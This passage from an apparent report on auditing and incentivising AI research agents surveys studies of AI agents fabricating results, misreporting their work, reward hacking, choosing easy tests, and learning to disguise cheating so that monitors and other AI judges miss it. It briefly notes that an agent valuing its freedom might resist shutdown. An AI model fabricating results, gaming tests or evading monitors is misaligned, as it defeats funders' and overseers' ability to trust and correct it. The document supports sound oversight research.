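All these comparisons need a score, and much research doesn't have one. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by withholding the scoring method and the practice scores on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with scores. Both models tried to build their own practice tests, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

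Those tasks still had a hidden score. When there is none, a funder can have experts judge the finished work, as Kirgis and colleagues did, but this is slow and happens after the money is spent. Alternatively, the funder can ask what decision the experiment could change.

Economists define the value of information as the expected payoff of deciding after seeing a result, minus the expected payoff of deciding now. For example, suppose a funder about to train a large model can use its present recipe or a new one. The new recipe has a 30% chance of saving 10,000 GPU-hours and a 70% chance of using an extra 5,000. Adopting it untested would lose 500 GPU-hours on average, so without more information the funder should keep the present recipe.

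Now an agent proposes a trial that uses 500 GPU-hours. It would approve a good recipe 80% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. If the funder switches only when the trial approves the new recipe, the expected saving is

0.3 × 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 2,050 GPU-hours.

Without the trial the funder would have saved nothing, so the trial is worth 2,050 GPU-hours, or 1,550 after subtracting its own use. The same trial can be worth much less if the funder starts with a different opinion:

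| Chance that the new recipe is good | Expected saving without the trial | Expected saving with the trial | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 2,050 | 2,050 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 3,750 | 1,250 |
| 90% | 8,500 | 8,500 | 0 |

At 2%, most approvals would be false alarms, so the funder should keep the present recipe whatever the trial's result. At 90%, it should switch even after a bad result. The trial is worthless in both cases because no result would change the decision. The repeater's experiment had the same fault, since three sound trials had already answered its question.

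This is a better test than whether the decision actually changed. At 30%, the trial would leave the current recipe in place about 69% of the time and would still be worth running. But the calculation undervalues research whose uses nobody can foresee, such as the semiconductor work that led to the transistor.

### Forecasts logged in advance

The calculation depends on the 30% estimate, which may come from the agent requesting the compute. A locked forecast in each job record lets the funder check such estimates later. If an agent is well calibrated, about 30% of the ideas it gives a 30% chance of being good will turn out to be good.

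If an agent gives each of 50 ideas a 30% chance of being good and only six are, the agent is almost certainly overconfident. Accurate forecasts would produce a result that poor only about once in 400 times. The funder can then replace 30% with the agent's actual record of 12%, which lowers the trial's value from 2,050 GPU-hours to 520, barely more than the 500 it uses. But this check needs many forecasts. One success in ten would be weak evidence of overconfidence, since an agent with accurate 30% forecasts would do that badly about 15% of the time.

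The funder can also score each forecast with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and an agent gets the best score on average by reporting its honest estimate. If the true chance is 30%, an agent that forecasts 30% can expect a score of 0.21, while one that forecasts 80% can expect 0.46.

Some evidence suggests that AI models can make useful forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given the earlier results in the same run. They measured errors relative to how much scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone would cause an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. When Claude Opus 5 had to do more reasoning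 between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run, so logging forecasts may require little extra work.

People can keep the same kind of record. Xu and colleagues committed their predictions before running each experiment and published them with the outcomes.

### When funding depends on the measure

Each of these measures gets less reliable once an agent's funding depends on it. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why with the example of paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more time on the basic skills the test covers and less on curiosity or clear writing. Some might also cheat, like a teacher in South Carolina who gave her classes the answers to a state test in 1989.

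In a simple case of their model, where luck plays no part, the best reward for a unit of measured work is

α = B₁ − dB₂.

Here B₁ is the value of the measured work to the funder, B₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. For example, if an improved score is worth 100 GPU-hours to the funder, and pursuing it displaces 0.6 of a careful check worth 150 GPU-hours, the reward should be worth only 10 GPU-hours. If the check is worth 200, the formula gives −20, so the funder should not reward improved scores.

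Holmström and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when the measured work is useless without the unmeasured work, provided the worker is willing to do some work without a bonus. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a compute allowance that doesn't depend on its scores.

Using several measures makes gaming harder, because improving one dishonestly often shows up in another:

| Measure | How an agent could improve it without helping the funder | What might reveal this |
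|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | Spend far more on its own reasoning | Total cost in dollars |
| Share of experiments that succeed | Run only safe experiments | Value of information |
| Accuracy of forecasts | Run experiments with obvious results | Value of information |
| Value of information | Exaggerate the chance of success | Earlier forecasts compared with results |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining metrics for a similar reason, arguing that they can make up for each other's weaknesses. The metrics it proposes track how much AI research is done by AI, and include how companies distribute their compute. Gaming is less of a problem for these metrics because they are meant to observe a trend, not to reward anyone for it.

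Adding measures cannot solve the problem completely, because some aspects of good research will always go unmeasured. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) use Holmström and Milgrom's theory to prove that an AI agent with limited effort, whose behaviour depends partly on its scores, will generally put too little effort into whatever isn't scored. They expect this to get worse as agents gain more tools, because tools can also go wrong in combination. Going from five tools to twenty raises the number of pairs from 10 to 190, and a funder is unlikely to add measures that fast. The proof doesn't show how large the loss is, so an extra measure may still be well worth having.

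Holmström and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A funder could reward one agent for its scores and have a second agent, whose funding doesn't depend on those scores, check whether the experiments are sound. TasteVal divides the work differently, between choosing experiments and coding them, but it gives some idea of the cost of using two agents. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it worked through a separate Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The divided version cost $190 per run, compared with $101 for the undivided one, partly because it included extra agents to monitor the other two.

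## Inspecting logs, code and results

A compute multiplier or a forecast score is only as reliable as the records behind it, so somebody has to check that the runs happened as the agent reported. A funder with thousands of runs can't inspect them all but can usually learn enough from a sample.

### How many runs to check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, explains why auditing only some reports makes sense. In his model, a lender backs a project whose return only the borrower can see, unless somebody pays for an audit. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower promises a set payment and is audited only after claiming to have earned too little to make it. A borrower who pays in full can't gain by lying, because the payment would be the same however much the project had earned.

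Townsend then shows that auditing a random share of the bad reports can be better than auditing all of them. The risk of an audit keeps the borrower honest, and fewer audits cost less. Later theory extends this to much more general settings and shows that the auditor should also reward people whose reports turn out to be true.

The share to audit depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose. Suppose cheating gains an agent 10 if nobody notices and costs it 90 if an audit catches it. If the funder audits a share q of runs, the agent can expect to gain

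(1 − q) × 10 − q × 90 = 10 − 100q.

The agent's expected gain from cheating falls to zero when the funder audits one run in ten. If audits catch only 80% of the cheating in the runs they examine, the rate has to rise to 12.5%. Penalties for AI agents may be weak, and if the agent can lose only 10, the funder has to audit half of all runs.

Deterrence doesn't help with honest mistakes, so the funder has to find them. If 2% of runs are faulty, the chance that n random checks all miss the faulty ones is 0.98ⁿ. The funder therefore needs 149 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty run, and this number is about the same for 10,000 runs as for a million. If only one run in a thousand is faulty, the funder needs 2,995 checks, so random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults.

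### Costly and surprising runs

A funder should aim some checks at the runs where a fault would matter most. Suppose an agent makes 980 runs of 10 GPU-hours each and 20 runs of 500. The 20 large runs account for just over half the compute, but a random sample of 50 runs would include only one of them on average. If the funder instead checked all 20 and another 30 at random, the same number of checks would cover more than half the compute.

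Surprisingly good results also deserve a closer look. Suppose 2% of runs are faulty and always appear to produce a large improvement, while 5% of sound runs actually produce one. Then 29% of the large improvements are false, and checking one of them is about 14 times as likely to find a fault as checking a run at random. A bug is also a plausible explanation for an unexpected failure, such as a method having no effect when the agent was 95% sure it would work.

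It is best to check the reports that an agent would gain from falsifying. In Townsend's model these are claims of low returns, which reduce what the borrower has to pay. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a funder who divides a resource among several agents that all want as much as possible, but who can audit only a few of them. The funder does best by randomly auditing claims above a cutoff. An AI agent scored on its results has a reason to exaggerate success, while one that has diverted compute has a reason to report a failed experiment.

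Some checks should still be random. An agent that knew the funder audited only large runs could hide its faults in small ones. Targeted checks also can't show how common faults are, because auditors aim them where faults are most likely.

### What the paper leaves out

An auditor needs more than the agent's final report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults in two AI systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen the answers in training. Each example was a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether to accept or reject it.

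The researchers tested whether the systems would choose easy tests by giving them a list of 20 datasets with meaningless names and the previous best score for each, and asking them to pick four. In The AI Scientist v2's research plans, 47% of the choices came from the easiest of five groups of datasets, compared with 18% when the researchers left out the previous scores. Agent Laboratory usually picked the first four on the list, whatever they were.

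Data leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training. To check for it, researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method that had not seen those labels could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither of the two systems tested had used the test data in training. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of at least 97% in four of its 20 runs, because it had invented its own data or used only part of what it was given. Its papers did not always mention this.

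To test for metric misuse, which means choosing whichever measure looks best, the team supplied two equally valid scoring formulas and added errors that lowered one score more than the other. Neither system deliberately picked the formula that made its results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which formula its instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes used a different measure instead of either formula.

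The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both showed post-hoc selection bias, which means trying several things and reporting the one with the best test result. That result is then no longer an independent check, because it helped to choose the winner. The team gave each system five finished attempts, then reversed their test scores so that the weakest attempt in development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that attempt before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

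Luo and colleagues then had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit 200 projects for each fault. Half of the projects had the fault and half did not. Where there were too few natural examples, the researchers planted the fault, for instance by adding the test set to the training data and editing the log to match. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code:

| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
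|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy tests | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones, a serious problem if faults are rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs were faulty, this auditor would flag about 16 of them along with 294 sound runs, so only about one flag in twenty would be right. It could still narrow 1,000 runs down to about 310 for a closer look, but it would miss about four faulty ones. Newer models may well do better, but a funder should measure the false-alarm rate before acting on an AI auditor's flags.

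### Papers that do not match their files

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how often papers and records disagree when nobody has planted a fault. In its test set-up, *ResearchArena*, three AI agents wrote 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer from Stanford scored each paper from the manuscript alone. All three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code, logs and results, and the researchers also checked the papers against the files themselves.

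| | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Kimi Code, K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone, out of 10 | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with access to the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's average score was close to that of papers people submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its lead over Codex almost disappeared when reviewers could also see the files. The two sets of scores came from different reviewers with different instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. The mismatches between numbers in the papers and the stored output are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on a reviewer's judgment.

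One of Claude Code's papers reported testing 87 programs, but the files supported only 20. In another case, Kimi Code had written preset results into its code and added random variation to them to produce "measurements". Codex's papers were much more honest, but some were underpowered, and an auditor who checked only for fabrication would have passed most of those.

An auditor also needs to check more than whether the code runs. Some conferences award badges for working code, but, as *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out, working code doesn't prove that it produced the results in the paper. An author could submit working code and report the numbers from a more favourable run. To rule this out, the funder needs a record of the original output that the agent could not edit. Schön's investigators had no such record because his data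 had been deleted. Zhang and colleagues also gave their reviewers read-only access so that they couldn't alter the evidence.

### TasteVal's auditing agent

On TasteVal, the test that produces the compute multiplier, Jaffe and Sherburn have an AI agent audit every run for reward hacking. The auditor runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and can read the original task and all the transcripts and logs. A fresh copy examines each run and has up to 100 turns to decide whether each submission got its score in a way the task does not permit.

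The researchers then check every flagged submission themselves and discard those they confirm as cheating. If the run's official entry is among them, the unflagged submission with the highest practice score replaces it. If nothing is left, the run gets the score of the weak starting solution. Human confirmation prevents false alarms from lowering an honest agent's score, but it can't catch cheating that the auditor missed, because nobody reviews the unflagged submissions in the same way.

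The auditor flagged no official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting. Some other models had a few flagged submissions, and Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, at 10% of runs. The most common violation, a third of all invalid submissions, was training on the practice data, which every task forbids. This raises the practice score without improving the solution on new data.

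Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rates partly to careful instructions and to tasks that leave little room for cheating, so the same models might behave worse elsewhere. The sample is also small, with at most 48 runs per model at any setting. A model that cheated in 6% of its runs would have about a 5% chance of showing no cheating in 48 runs. Opus 5 had flagged official submissions in only two runs (4%) at medium effort and in none at its highest setting.

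### Checking before the agent stops

An audit can also happen while the agent still has compute left. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) built a monitor that waits until an experiment has finished and its result files are complete, then sends a summary to a second AI model acting as judge. Depending on the judge's advice, the monitor can reject the agent's preferred result or reopen a run the agent has declared finished.

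In one test, a judge reviewed the work of an agent that was improving a model of how much land burns in wildfires. The existing model predicted too much fire in places that seldom burn. Lowering the predictions everywhere would help there but could ruin them for boreal forests, which do burn. In one run, the agent produced two versions with almost identical overall scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767. The higher-scoring version had cut accuracy in one boreal region by 0.086, while the other had cut it by only 0.004. This damage didn't show in the overall score because it was averaged with improvements elsewhere. The judge rejected the higher-scoring version, and the other was accepted.

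The monitor also stopped agents from giving up early, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents had done. In one run, it made the agent try more combinations, but the agent still kept the original model. The extra experiments might have produced a worthwhile negative result or just used more computing power. A monitor that reopens runs should therefore have to identify what the next experiment could change. Otherwise, it may lead agents to use too much computing power instead of too little.

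Srinivasan and Paragiri present one clear case of a winning candidate being overruled, but they don't estimate how often the monitor improves a decision. Their judge and agent were both GPT-5.5. The judge had a separate role and no candidate of its own, but it might still miss the same errors as the agent.

### Running the experiment again

Logs can show that a result is genuine, but it may still be due to luck, because training usually begins with random numbers. The computer generates these from a starting value called a seed. An auditor can repeat a run with the same seed to check that the record is accurate, although some hardware gives slightly different results each time. Repeating the run with a new seed tests whether the result depended on luck.

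Suppose scores from identical training runs have a standard deviation of two points, and an agent reports a three-point gain after training one model with its change and one without. A change with no effect would produce a gain at least that large about 14% of the time. If the auditor trains five new models each way and the average gain is still three points, that probability falls to about 1%. At 50 GPU-hours per model, this check uses 500 GPU-hours, so it makes sense only for results that will affect a larger decision.

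AI agents may not measure how much results vary between runs unless prompted. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. An auditor can therefore learn a lot by checking the log for repeat runs before running any more.

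If the agent saved its models, the auditor can score them on held-out data, which the agent has never used. This takes less computing power because nothing has to be trained. It would show that the tuner's gain existed only on the practice test. But the auditor should reveal as little as possible about the new scores, since Wen and colleagues' agents learned to exploit repeated scoring.

Both checks are far easier for software than for most laboratory science. An auditor can copy the original code, data and settings exactly, while a biologist may need new animals, fresh samples and a skilled technician, and a failed repeat may prove as little as it did in Schön's field. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each for their study of predictions. But repeating a training run that used thousands of processors could cost as much as the original, so funders may have to rely on smaller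 versions of the run and held-out data.

### Who chooses the auditor

An audit is worth little if the auditor has a reason to approve the work. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors, often paying less than the measurements cost to take. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of these audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible.

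The researchers and the state regulator randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a new system with four changes. This system assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. From the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

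AI research has arrangements similar to the one in Gujarat. For example, a subordinate judged the exploration of Kirgis and colleagues' agents. A funder can avoid such arrangements by choosing the auditor itself, paying for audits from a separate budget and having someone repeat some of the audits. It should reward auditors for accuracy, because auditors that earned more for each fault they reported would have a reason to invent faults.

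It is harder to make an auditor independent of the agent when both are copies of the same model. Two auditors that each miss 20% of faults independently would together miss 4%, but two copies of one model could still miss close to 20% if they miss the same faults. Ding and colleagues describe an early example in which the creators of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

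A model may also favour its own papers. In *ResearchArena*, Codex rated its own papers a full point above Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers rated Claude Code's about half a point above Codex's on average. That could be favouritism, or Codex may have given more weight to accuracy, which was a strength of its papers. Claude Code showed no comparable preference for its own work. Zhang and colleagues found that differences in strictness mattered more. Codex gave the same 117 papers an average of 2.9, and Kimi Code gave them 5.7. A funder that changes reviewers halfway through a project could easily mistake a stricter reviewer's lower scores for a decline in the research.

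Using a model from another developer should reduce shared errors, but the funder still has to measure what the auditor misses. It can plant known faults, as Luo and colleagues did, and count how many the auditor finds. The funder should also test whether the agent can influence the auditor. Luo and colleagues note that some human researchers hid messages in their papers to sway AI reviewers, and an agent could do the same in a log. Outside testers can find weaknesses that a developer overlooked, as METR (2026) did in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents.

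### Auditing a run that found nothing

Suppose an agent spends 500 GPU-hours testing whether removing duplicate documents from the training data makes a small language model better at answering questions. The agent reports no improvement. The funder picks the run for a random audit.

The auditor begins with what the agent and the funder knew beforehand. According to the locked record, there was a 25% chance that cleaning the data would raise the score by two points, which would save 10,000 GPU-hours on a later project, and a 75% chance of no gain. The agent planned to train four models on the cleaned data and four on the original, and to recommend cleaning if the average score rose by at least one point. Scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, so this test would detect a two-point gain 92% of the time. Adopting the cleaned data by mistake would do no harm, so the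 expected saving was 0.25 × 0.92 × 10,000, or 2,300 GPU-hours, well above the 500 the test would use.

The auditor then checks whether the agent did what it had planned:

| Check | Finding | What would have changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's archive | No earlier trial of the question | Several sound trials with the same answer |
| Scheduling system's list of jobs | Eight training runs of 60 GPU-hours and one that crashed after 20 | Jobs unrelated to the question |
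| Training files | Duplicates removed for one group only | The same file used for both groups |
| Original output of the scoring program | Averages of 61.3 with cleaning and 61.1 without, as reported | Different numbers in the report |
| Saved models on new questions | A difference of 0.1 points | A clear gain that the first test had missed |
| One cleaned-data run repeated with a new seed | A score of 61.0 | A score far outside the usual variation |

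The agent's report didn't mention the crashed run. The log shows that the disk filled up, and that the agent then freed some space and restarted the run with the same settings. The agent should have reported the crash, but the crash wasted only 4% of the compute, and the agent gained nothing by leaving it out.

The training files are the most important check here. If a mistyped file name had given both groups the same data, the bill, the scores and the conclusion could all have looked no different, but the funder would have learned nothing from the experiment. An honest mistake would have wasted the money even though the plan was sound.

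Repeating one run and scoring the saved models uses about 61 GPU-hours, which cost $183 at $3 each. Two hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour bring the cost of the audit to $383, about a quarter of the $1,500 spent on the original run. Auditing one in ten such runs would add about 2.6% to the funder's bill.

The auditor classifies the spending as productive exploration. The average gain was only 0.2 points, a result about 25 times as likely if cleaning does nothing as if it adds two points. The run lowered the probability of a two-point gain from 25% to about 1%, so the funder can leave the duplicates in.

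## Acting on what an audit finds

The audit of the duplicate-document run left the funder with little to correct besides an unreported crash. If the auditor had found that the agent used its 500 GPU-hours to tune a score, the funder would have had to act. A funder can punish a scientist by refusing the next grant, telling the university or publishing the finding. These measures may have no effect on an AI agent, which has no salary, career or reputation of its own.

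Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds that most of the usual ways of controlling human agents fit AI badly. Bonuses and fines work only on an agent that wants money, public disgrace only on one that cares what people think, and the threat of dismissal only on one that would rather continue. Developers could train agents to care about such things, but Kolt warns that this might backfire. An agent with its own money to protect would have a conflict of interest with its funder, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist a shutdown.

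Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem, because human agents usually cause trouble through their motives, whereas AI agents often lack competence. That fits Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which ran underpowered tests with most of their money unspent, since threatening them with a smaller budget would not have taught them to design a better test.

### What each remedy changes

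| Remedy | Effect on the current run | Effect on later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Saves the remaining compute | None |
| Cut the next budget | None | Less to waste, but also less to use well |
| Discard the result | None | Keeps other agents from building on it |
| Change the instructions | Changes the agent's behaviour if it follows them | Same, for every agent that receives them |
| Retrain the model | None | Changes every copy of the new version |
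| Replace the model | Ends it | Removes the old habits and brings unknown ones |

Stopping a run, cutting a budget and discarding a result mainly limit the loss. A funder who stops a bad run after 200 of its 500 GPU-hours saves 300, but the next copy of the agent starts with the same tendencies and may have no record of what happened. If an agent wastes 40% of its compute, halving its budget will probably halve the useful work along with the waste.

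Discarding a result is urgent if other experiments depend on it. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a 2026 research agenda posted on a forum, points out that one uncaught error can invalidate a whole branch of a project, and that its cause gets harder to trace as the branch grows. The funder therefore also has to find and recheck the later jobs that relied on the result, which is much easier if the job records link them.

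New instructions are usually the easiest way to change an agent's behaviour, but they can have side effects. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) describes AI agents that broke their contracts when it suited them. Prompts that prohibited this made it less common but often reduced utility substantially. It may be safer to change what the agent can see or do, for example by hiding the practice score from the tuner.

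Only retraining or replacing the model changes the habits an agent has before it reads any instructions. A funder who rents a model usually can't retrain it, so sending the logs to the model's developer may be the most useful step.

### Incentives and training signals

The funder could give the tuner an incentive by warning that it will lose its next budget if it tunes on the practice test. This works only if the agent takes the warning into account when choosing what to do. A developer could also use a training signal, letting the agent finish, giving the run a low score and adjusting the model's weights to make such behaviour less likely. This can change later versions of the model even if the agent never knew about the score, but it can't change the run that was scored.

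Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, sets three conditions for a real incentive. First, the funder must be able to set the incentive, and the agent must be able to observe it when acting. Second, it must depend on verified results, since an agent can simply claim a bonus that depends on its own report. Third, it must affect what the agent can do or gain. A promise of extra compute that the agent can never spend fails this third condition.

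Su tested two models on 60 tasks, in 240 runs. Mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agents more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost, so each success cost nearly three times as much. This is weak evidence that the agents were working for a reward, because more resources would help an agent whether or not it wanted them. The rest of Su's evidence comes from simulations.

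Other experiments have found that incentives do matter. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews several and concludes that language models respond to contracts, to whether others can observe them and to how the situation is described. In one of these experiments, models playing the employer chose a type of contract and models playing the worker chose how much costly effort to make. A model's choice of effort in a game may be weak evidence of how carefully it would check its data several days into a project.

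### Training on positive results

A developer who trains research agents has to decide which runs deserve a high score. The simplest rule is to reward positive results, but like a milestone that demands an early improvement, this pushes the model towards small adjustments and away from bold ideas. Suppose every positive result scores 1 and every negative result scores 0. A small adjustment with a 90% chance of saving 100 GPU-hours then scores 0.9 on average. A bold idea with a 10% chance of saving 10,000 GPU-hours averages only 0.1, although its expected saving is about eleven times as large.

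Scientists on short grants may also learn to avoid risk, since NIH renews risky grants less often than safe ones. But a scientist who wins a longer grant can become bolder. What a model learned in training affects every run, so a funder's promise to forgive failure may do little to change its behavior. Even Manso's contract, which pays nothing for an early success alone, might not affect an AI agent much unless it was used as a scoring rule in training.

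Scoring runs by the size of the saving would favour the bold idea, but only if the developer trained on enough runs to include some of its rare successes. The developer could instead give productive exploration a high score whatever the result. Another AI model would probably have to judge which exploration was productive, because there would be thousands of training runs to score. That model would sometimes be wrong, and the agent would be learning to satisfy it.

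### When penalties teach concealment

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a developer monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating and penalises the model in training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), summarising the study in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, write that the penalty can fail to stop the cheating and can lead the model to disguise its reasoning. Training rewards the model for avoiding the penalty, whether it does so by not cheating or by cheating in a way the monitor misses.

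Wong and colleagues found similar evasion in a small model, Qwen3-4B, which gave answers without written reasoning. They trained it on programming problems and left a loophole that let it replace the tests for its own code. They tried two kinds of monitor, an AI judge that read the answers and a probe that measured signs of cheating in the model's internal activity. When they penalised the model each time a monitor flagged cheating, it still ended up cheating in most training runs.

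The model had learned to make its cheating look innocent. It added explanations after the code in 5% of cheating answers without a monitor and in 29% with the judge. Some answers printed "All tests passed!" These tricks also worked on three judges that had played no part in the training. Their accuracy fell by 30–34%, compared with 43% for the original judge. A funder can't assume that a second AI auditor will catch cheating that a model has learned to hide from the first.

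Predictable mistakes did more damage than frequent ones. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the wrong answer at random 10% or 30% of the time. The simulated monitors worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the model had no pattern to exploit.

Later evidence on penalties is mixed. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which a monitor's score fell while the behaviour it was meant to measure continued. *hacktrace* (2026) cites a study in which penalties from a probe almost eliminated reward hacking.

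How the developer applies the penalty may explain part of the difference. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested monitors on the same text examples of cheating before and after training. The monitor still flagged nearly all the examples after it was used to adjust the model's reward, but it flagged none after the model was trained directly to lower the monitor's reading. However, Wong and colleagues found that ordinary reward penalties were enough to shift a model's internal activity away from what the probe could detect.

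Developers can reduce the risk. Wong and colleagues tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This prevented the internal shift, though the model still exploited weaknesses that the probe had from the start. The change brought no benefit with the judge. Training on easier problems also helped, probably because the model could earn more of its reward honestly. Without any monitor, 60% of training runs on easy problems ended in cheating, compared with all of those on hard problems. Combining such changes cut invented facts and flattery in two other tasks, in some cases to the level of a model trained without the loophole. But no method eliminated cheating without some loss of performance.

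A funder that passes audit findings to a developer should keep some checks out of training, so that it can tell whether the agent has improved or just become harder to catch. These checks should use different kinds of evidence, such as firewall records, new test data and repeat runs, because the same tricks may work on another judge reading the same reports.

### Sharing gains with an agent that bears no losses

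A funder could reward an agent with a share of the value its experiments create, instead of penalising faults. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, explain why this may not deter poor experiments. They model a company whose engineers propose changes to a product. The company launches any change that passes a noisy test, so a harmful change sometimes gets through by luck. The engineer knows more than the company about how harmful a change might be, and the company can recover only a limited amount from the engineer if the change does harm.

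For example, suppose an agent proposes changes to a training recipe, and the funder adopts any change that passes a test. A test costs 200 GPU-hours, of which the agent's scoring rule charges it 40, or 20%. In return, the agent gets credit for 20% of whatever the change saves. Every change has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 GPU-hours, in which case it passes 80% of the time. Only the agent knows what the change will do otherwise:

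| What the change does otherwise | Expected net saving | Agent's expected gain if it shares losses | Agent's expected gain if it bears no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also saves 1,000 and passes 80% of the time | 600 | 120 | 120 |
| Loses 4,000 and passes 20% of the time | −200 | −40 | 40 |
| Loses 20,000 and never passes | 200 | 40 | 40 |

An agent that shares the losses runs only the worthwhile tests. An agent that bears no losses also tests one change that isn't worth testing, which might lose 4,000 GPU-hours, because the agent gets a share of the gains and ignores the harm. Another change might lose 20,000 GPU-hours, but it is safer to test because the test always catches the problem.

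Liu and colleagues propose combining a share of the long-term value with a fixed bonus for every change that passes. The best mix depends on whether the known possibility alone, here the 50% chance of saving 1,000 GPU-hours, would justify the test. If it would not, perhaps because most changes do nothing, the bonus alone is often best. The bonus still favours better changes because they pass more often, and it doesn't matter how little the agent can lose.

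In the example, the known possibility justifies the test, so the limit on the agent's losses matters. If the agent can lose a lot, sharing the value is enough to make it choose the right tests. If it can lose a moderate amount, the funder needs both the share and the bonus. If it can lose almost nothing, no combination works. A bonus would make things worse here, because the change that might lose 4,000 passes 50% of the time overall, while the safer one passes only 40% of the time.

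The funder can still do reasonably well if it gives up some worthwhile tests. Suppose it drops the value share and gives a bonus of 60 GPU-hours for each pass. The agent then expects to gain 8 GPU-hours from testing the best change and to lose 10 or 16 on the others, so it tests only the best one. The funder misses a test worth 200, but it avoids the harmful one and gives the agent an average of 48 for the best change instead of 160. Liu and colleagues similarly find that a bonus alone is best if the funder cares only about experiments with a large enough expected gain, provided the agent's private knowledge takes the simple form in this example.

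The model describes human engineers, who can be motivated by bonuses, while an AI agent can't spend money. But a training score can go below zero, so a developer can penalize an agent for harmful results in a way that an employer can't penalize an engineer. However, the harm may appear months after training has ended. Heavy penalties also have side effects. Under Wong and colleagues' strongest probe penalties, 40% of training runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

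### Reruns, copies and shared flaws

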